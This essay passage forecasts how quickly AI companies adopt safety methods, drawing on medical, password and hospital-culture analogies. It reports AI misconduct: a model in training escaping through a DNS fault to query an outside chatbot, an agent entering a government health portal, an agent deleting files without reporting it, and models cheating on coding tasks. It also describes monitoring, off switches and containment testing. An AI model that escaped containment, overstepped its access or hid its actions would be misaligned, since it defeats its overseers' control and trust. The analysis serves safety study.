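Before July, OpenAI monitored its models most closely where it saw the greatest risk, and did not cover every training run or test in which a model used tools. By mid-August it required monitoring for all such training and testing of models at least as capable as its Sol model. The extra checks use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work they monitor. OpenAI also acknowledges that rebuilding its research systems for safety was very expensive and caused delays.

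One of the August changes followed from a written policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the highest level of risk, even one the company doesn't plan to release. On 7 August the company decided that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that level for cyberattacks, and within 11 days it had added monitoring for all use of Astra with tools. For models one level down, the framework's rule applies to release, but the problems in July came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

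The September escape tested how well the new measures worked. A model in training exploited a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI had said in August that its teams were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert had top priority, they missed that deadline by about two hours.

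OpenAI has since built a central off switch that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to the company's *Control Room*. In September, however, most of the delay seems to have come before anyone decided to intervene.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection because it does not yet trust their alignment alone to prevent harm. It monitors all their output during research and staff use, and has its strongest models continually try to break out, to find gaps in their containment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

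AI companies are at an earlier stage with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier training run continues, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". That September document states an intention, so its date is not the date of adoption.

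The choice of start date matters here as much as it did for clot-dissolving drugs. OpenAI announced major changes about six weeks after the incident. But Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research had published experiments in December 2023 on safeguards designed to work even if a model is trying to get around them. Counting from then, OpenAI took more than two and a half years to extend monitoring to all of its frontier training and testing with tools. It already used some monitoring and isolation before July, so the incident mainly changed how much of its work these safeguards covered.

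All of this concerns only the company that had the accident. In October, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, especially risks that arise during development. The institute wants to help companies agree on better practices but does not intend to make them compulsory.

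## Whether medicine's rates apply to AI companies

Surgeons adopted anaesthesia within months but took about a generation to adopt antisepsis, although each dealt with one of the worst problems in nineteenth-century surgery. In *Slow Ideas*, Gawande (2013) compares the two to ask why some practices spread faster than others.

On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in a Boston hospital while a surgeon cut a tumour from the patient's jaw. A report of the operation appeared on 18 November, and by mid-December surgeons in Paris and London were using ether. Within seven years, nearly every hospital in Britain and America had adopted anaesthesia. But two decades after Lister published his antiseptic method, a trainee at the same Boston hospital saw surgeons barely washing their hands and operating in coats stiff with old blood.

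Gawande rejects three explanations for why surgeons adopted ether faster than carbolic acid. Both methods would have attracted paying patients, both contradicted what surgeons believed, and both were awkward to use. The first remaining difference is that pain was obvious and ether stopped it at once, while germs were invisible and infections showed only well after the operation. The second is that ether made the surgeon's work easier because the patient lay still, while carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands.

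The sociologist Everett Rogers listed five qualities that help a new practice spread: it is clearly better than the old one, fits what people already believe and value, is simple, can be tried on a small scale, and has results that others can see. *Explaining high and low performers in complex intervention trials* describes a later model for health services that keeps these qualities and adds features of the organisation and its surroundings.

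Such lists are more useful for explaining adoption afterwards than for measuring what drives it. Schmidtke and colleagues coded their interviews about surgical trials for 41 possible influences. The only consistent pattern was that interviewees cited other evidence when practice had followed a trial late or not at all. Each factor below is therefore a reason to raise or lower an estimate, but nobody has measured by how much.

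### How many people have to change

Medicine is slow partly because thousands of people have to change what they do. Austria could order all its midwives to disinfect their hands, but each of them still had to buy the carbolic acid and use it. Dexamethasone spread within weeks in the 22 American hospitals where one committee could rewrite the treatment rules. Rogers thought practices generally spread fastest when a few people in authority decide for everyone, though the people who have to carry out the decision may get around it.

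The strongest reason to expect shorter lags than in medicine is that an AI company can make many changes in one place. If a small team alters how it trains a model, every customer gets the altered model without anyone having to persuade them.

It is a weaker reason for procedures that many teams must follow, such as monitoring every test of an unreleased model. Central decisions can also fail in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally broke their own rules on grading a model's reasoning.

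### Whether the benefit is visible and prompt

People adopt a preventive practice now to avoid something bad later. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, says such practices spread rather slowly, partly because the reward is delayed.

Gawande watched this happen in a cold delivery room in northern India. A nurse had wrapped a newborn boy separately from his mother, although she had learned in training to place babies against the mother's skin. Skin-to-skin contact costs nothing and cuts deaths among small or premature babies by a third. The nurse had offered it, but the mother said she was too cold, and the baby looked fine. A baby who is a few degrees too cold does not look ill until much later, usually after the family has gone home. If he then dies, the nurse may never hear of it.

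Many AI safety methods are preventive in the same way, so a company that avoids a disaster sees nothing unusual. Other methods show their benefit quickly. For example, a team can count how often a model cheats on coding tasks before and after a change. The adoption lag should be shorter for those methods than for methods that prevent rare accidents.

When accidents do happen, outsiders may also not hear of them. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister said on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics on 18 June. Nobody outside the organisations involved could have learned from the incident during those 14 weeks.

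### Who bears the cost

Doctors respond less to evidence when acting on it would cost them money. In *Selective Hearing*, Howard, David and Hockenberry (2016) used records of every relevant procedure in Florida from 1998 to 2010. Surgeons there performed fewer knee arthroscopies after the 2002 trial of the operation, but the decline was smaller in surgery centres that doctors owned. Doctors in both kinds of centre could read the same trial, so ignorance is unlikely to explain the difference.

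AI companies bear most of the cost of a safety method, but much of the benefit goes to other people. The July 2026 break-in, for example, harmed Hugging Face as well as OpenAI. Monitoring uses computing power, and delaying a release can lose customers to a rival. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

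Companies do sometimes accept the cost. On 28 September OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, as Ortutay reports. The delay followed months of embarrassing incidents, so it is weak evidence of what a company would give up for a danger that nobody has seen yet. Cost should slow the adoption of expensive methods and hardly affect cheap ones. When a method also makes a better product, as training on human preferences did, the company has a commercial reason to adopt it quickly.

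### Accepted theory and strength of evidence

*The tomato effect* (1984) describes how doctors sometimes reject effective treatments because they make no sense under current theory. The name comes from North Americans who refused to eat tomatoes because they thought tomatoes were poisonous. The paper's medical examples include colchicine for gout and aspirin for rheumatoid arthritis.

Existing theory is probably a smaller obstacle to adoption in AI than in medicine. AI researchers have few settled explanations of why a model behaves as it does, and they are used to surprising results. Meta acted on the Chinchilla finding in less than a year, even though it overturned the accepted advice on model size. Giving a model permission to cheat during training is more counterintuitive, because it sounds like encouraging the behaviour a company wants to prevent. A manager who has to defend the method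 to customers or regulators may hesitate even if the researchers are convinced. Companies should therefore take a little longer to adopt a surprising finding.

Weak evidence is a bigger problem. In *Good measures improve clinical care*, the National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of health care quality, describes a trial of beta blockers after heart attacks. Researchers stopped the trial nine months early because 7.2 percent of patients on the drug had died, compared with 9.8 percent of the control group. A doctor reading that result knew what the researchers had counted and why it mattered.

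AI safety has no agreed equivalent of such a trial. The evidence for a method is often one company's experiment on its own model, using a measure of bad behaviour that the same researchers designed, and the next model may respond differently. A rival that waits for someone to repeat the result, like a careful hospital after the first Belgian trial of tight blood-sugar control, may turn out to be right, but waiting still lengthens the lag in adoption.

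### Competition

Britain has tested the effect of competition on hospitals twice. In the 1990s, hospitals competed mainly on price, and buyers had little information about quality. In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage found that where competition was stronger, waiting times fell but more heart attack patients died. Hospitals had improved waiting times, which buyers could measure, and cut back on aspects of care that buyers couldn't.

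A reform in the following decade had better results. By then the government set the prices, so hospitals had to attract patients in other ways. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) found that competition under these rules saved lives without raising costs. A critic writing for the Health Foundation thought the study relied on doubtful assumptions about hospital records and that competition had a marginal benefit at best.

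AI customers are closer to the hospital buyers of the 1990s. They can compare prices and see whether a model finishes their work, but they can't see how a company monitors its unreleased models. Competition should therefore slow the adoption of safeguards that customers can't see. It could speed up the adoption of methods whose effects they notice, since a business has good reason to avoid an agent that deletes another team's files and doesn't report it. Public tests of cheating make it easier to compare models on this kind of behavior.

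### Outside authority

Outside pressure can also speed adoption, as it seems to have done with beta blockers. About 15 years after the landmark trial, 62 percent of eligible American patients were getting them. Health plans had begun to report this figure publicly, and it rose to 85 percent by 1999. AHRQ's *The Impact of Public Reporting* says it later passed 96 percent, and the organisation that had introduced the measure retired it because there was little left to improve. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise might have happened without public reporting.

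Authority can also spread mistakes. Quality measures once encouraged tight blood-sugar control in intensive care and beta blockers around the time of surgery, and both may have increased deaths. People can rebel against a rule too. In 1974 American law required that new cars not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated this so much that Congress reversed the law.

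Governments have so far put more pressure on AI companies to publish policies than to use particular methods. Outside authority therefore justifies only a small adjustment to medicine's rates. A law that required a particular method, enforced by inspections, would justify a large adjustment, whether or not the method worked.

### The case for shorter lags

The best argument that AI companies will move faster than doctors is that they can learn faster. The Iowa farmers whom Ryan and Gross studied took about nine years on average from first hearing of hybrid corn to planting any, and another three or four years to plant nothing else. Farmers get one harvest a year, so those nine years gave them about nine chances to see how their neighbours' corn turned out. A team that can run a small training experiment every month could get that many results in nine months.

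People who make a discovery in AI may be able to use it themselves, or may work near the people who can, as happened at Anthropic with the finding about permission to cheat. Medical researchers who finish a trial usually have to wait for a journal to publish the results, a guideline committee to act on them, and thousands of clinicians they don't know to adopt them.

The best reply is that this explains only how quickly a company adopts its own findings. A rival has to trust the result, repeat it on a different model and fit it into its own plans. Results from small experiments may not hold for the largest models, and a company can afford to train only a few of those.

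Central control can also slow adoption as well as speed it up. If the head of a hospital ward dislikes a new treatment, doctors elsewhere can still adopt it and set an example. In a field of five companies, if one chief executive refuses to adopt a practice, at most 80 percent of companies will use it, however many of that company's researchers disagree with the decision.

### The case for longer lags

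Rare harms are hard to study even with fast experiments. Suppose a team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting that a method has halved some kind of bad behaviour, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

| Bad behaviour without the method | With the method | Test runs needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 runs | 1 in 20 | about 430 |
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 1 in 2,000 | about 47,000 |
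| 1 in 1 million runs | 1 in 2 million | about 47 million |

A company can run a few hundred tests in an afternoon and perhaps tens of thousands in a week. Running tens of millions of realistic tests would be very expensive, and the worst accidents may happen less than once in that many runs.

Secrecy slows adoption in another way. In the Bass model, with outside pressure p and imitation q, half of the eventual adopters have adopted after

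t = ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q).

In the Bass diffusion model, adoption depends on outside pressure (p) and imitation of earlier adopters (q). If p is 0.03 a year and q is 0.38, half of the potential adopters take up a practice in about 6.6 years. If nobody can see who has adopted it, q falls to zero and reaching half takes 23 years under the same outside pressure. The model suits thousands of doctors better than five companies, but the delay has the same cause in both cases, since doctors and companies can't copy a practice they haven't heard of.

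AI companies are only partly secretive. Researchers publish papers and take what they know with them when they change jobs. In late 2025, five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (summer 2026), the best grade for sharing information was a B+, but six of the nine companies got a D+ or lower.

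The strongest argument against expecting longer lags is that researchers can provoke rare harms instead of waiting for them, as Anthropic's team did by teaching a model to cheat. If a harm is made common in the laboratory, a few hundred runs may be enough to compare two methods. But researchers can provoke only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and a provoked harm may differ from one that arises naturally.

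Some harms have also become visible. The incidents of 2026 were closer to a patient's pain, which surgeons could see, than to germs, which they couldn't, and OpenAI responded within weeks. An optimist can reasonably expect the same elsewhere, but a company that reacts to an accident will mainly adopt methods against accidents of that type. In the same edition of the index, the best grade for existential safety, meaning preparation for risks to humanity's survival, was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

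### Counting a lag in models

A six-month lag is very short in medicine, but an AI company can release several models in that time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. If a company releases a model every three months, a six-month lag spans two releases, a three-year lag spans 12, and the 14-year median from the medical cases would span 56.

Some delays therefore look better than they are when measured in calendar time. Anthropic settled its position on training against visible reasoning about seven months after OpenAI's paper, which would have been very fast for a hospital, but it released both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 during those months.

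Version numbers are a rough unit, because one release may involve a new model trained from scratch and another a small revision. A better count is the number of training runs in which the company could have used the method but didn't. This also separates two causes of delay. If a company takes d months to decide and starts a suitable run every g months, the average lag is

d + g/2,

provided the decision comes at a random point between runs. A company that decides in one month has an average lag of two months for a method it can add to a revision every two months. For a method that it can use only in a yearly run from scratch, the average lag is seven months. No amount of persuasion can shorten the wait for the next run.

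In a hospital, the fifth year of delay in acting on evidence harms roughly as many patients as the first. AI models become more capable with each generation, so the last model trained without a safeguard may be the most dangerous. Slowing down releases can reduce the number of models trained without the safeguard, even if the company takes just as long to decide.

### Passwords and high-reliability hospitals

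Computer security is a closer comparison for AI companies than most of medicine is. For decades, organisations made staff change their passwords every few months so that a stolen password would soon stop working. In 2010, Yinqian Zhang and colleagues at the University of North Carolina tested this policy on old university accounts and found that people tended to change their passwords in predictable ways. For 17 percent of the accounts, someone who knew an old password needed about five guesses to find the new one.

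The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose advice many organisations follow, advised against routine password changes in 2017. Microsoft dropped them from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. In 2025, NIST prohibited them for anyone claiming to meet its standard. The lag from the 2010 study is 7, 9 or 15 years, depending on the endpoint, and none of these dates shows when half of organisations had stopped.

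The password case is discouraging because so much favoured a quick change. An administrator could turn off the rule with one setting at almost no cost, and staff would have welcomed the change. But a security manager who dropped the rule could expect blame after a break-in, and the payment card industry still required new passwords every 90 days. AI companies have fewer auditors to satisfy, so they should find it easier to abandon bad advice. The password case is well known because the old advice lasted so long, so it has the same selection problem as handwashing.

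Some safety methods are more like a way of working than a setting someone can change. High-reliability organisations, such as nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers, run dangerous, complicated operations with very few serious accidents. Their staff treat a near miss as a warning rather than a success, and in an emergency they let the person who knows most decide. Some hospitals began trying to copy these organisations in about 2007.

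Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI risk, has argued that companies planning to build very powerful AI need a similar culture and should start at once. Arnold's main example is Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa and reported a large fall in serious safety events after about eight years of effort. The evidence is thin because the hospital group was reporting on itself, and Arnold was not sure what its chart measured and assumed it exaggerated. Arnold still treats eight years as a rough lower limit for changing an organisation's culture.

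An AI company may change faster than that. Firms that design computer chips or self-driving cars face huge losses from a single mistake, so their testing team is often larger than their design team. A company can set up such a team without first changing how everybody thinks. Gawande's experience suggests it would still need to do more than write rules. He argues that punishments and bonuses can produce compliance, but that the aim is for people to do the right thing when nobody is watching.

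### An adjusted range

The forecast is the chance that three of the five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI) will use a newly published safety method, based on a correct but surprising finding, on their main models within two years. The medical cases gave a range of about 20 to 80 percent, depending on how much weight a forecaster put on median lags of 16 years, three years and half a year. Equal weights gave 46 percent. For AI companies, the 16-year median is best read as covering methods that most of them won't adopt in any period worth forecasting.

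Each factor can then move some weight between the slowest median and the fastest. Moving 10 percentage points of weight from 16 years to half a year raises the two-year chance by about 8.5 points, so the adjusted chance is

46 + 0.85n percent,

where n is the total number of points moved. It can't go above 33 or below −33, because each median starts with only a third of the weight.

The table applies this to two hypothetical methods, and every entry is a judgement. One method is a cheap change to training whose benefit appears in tests within weeks. The other is an expensive procedure that several departments must follow to prevent rare accidents.

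| Factor | Cheap change to training | Expensive company-wide procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many people must change | +20 | +5 |
| Visible and prompt benefit | +10 | −15 |
| Who bears the cost | 0 | −10 |
| Fit with accepted theory | −5 | −5 |
| Strength of evidence | −5 | −5 |
| Competition | 0 | −5 |
| Outside authority | 0 | +5 |
| Total | +20 | −30 |
| Chance within two years | 63% | 21% |

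The adjusted range is therefore about 20 to 65 percent, only somewhat narrower than the medical range, but a forecaster now has a reason to choose one end or the other.

The largest entry for the cheap method is the 20 points for needing so few people. Someone who thinks rivals rarely trust each other's results might halve it, which lowers the chance to 55 percent. Someone impressed by how fast AI teams can experiment might raise the 20 points to 30, which raises the chance to 72 percent. For the expensive procedure, removing the penalty for cost raises the chance to 29 percent.

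The two closer comparisons suggest that the low end may be slightly too high. The conversion formula used for the medical cases gives 18 percent for the seven-year median for password advice and 16 percent for the eight years at the Iowa hospitals. These are single cases with different endpoints, so they don't justify changing the table.

These figures are the chances that at least three of the five companies adopt a change. If the companies decided independently, a 21 percent chance that at least three adopt the expensive procedure would mean an 87 percent chance that at least one does and less than a 1 percent chance that all five do. The chance that all five adopt even the cheap change to training within two years would be only about 6 percent. If the companies copied one another, the chances for at least one, at least three and all five would be closer together.
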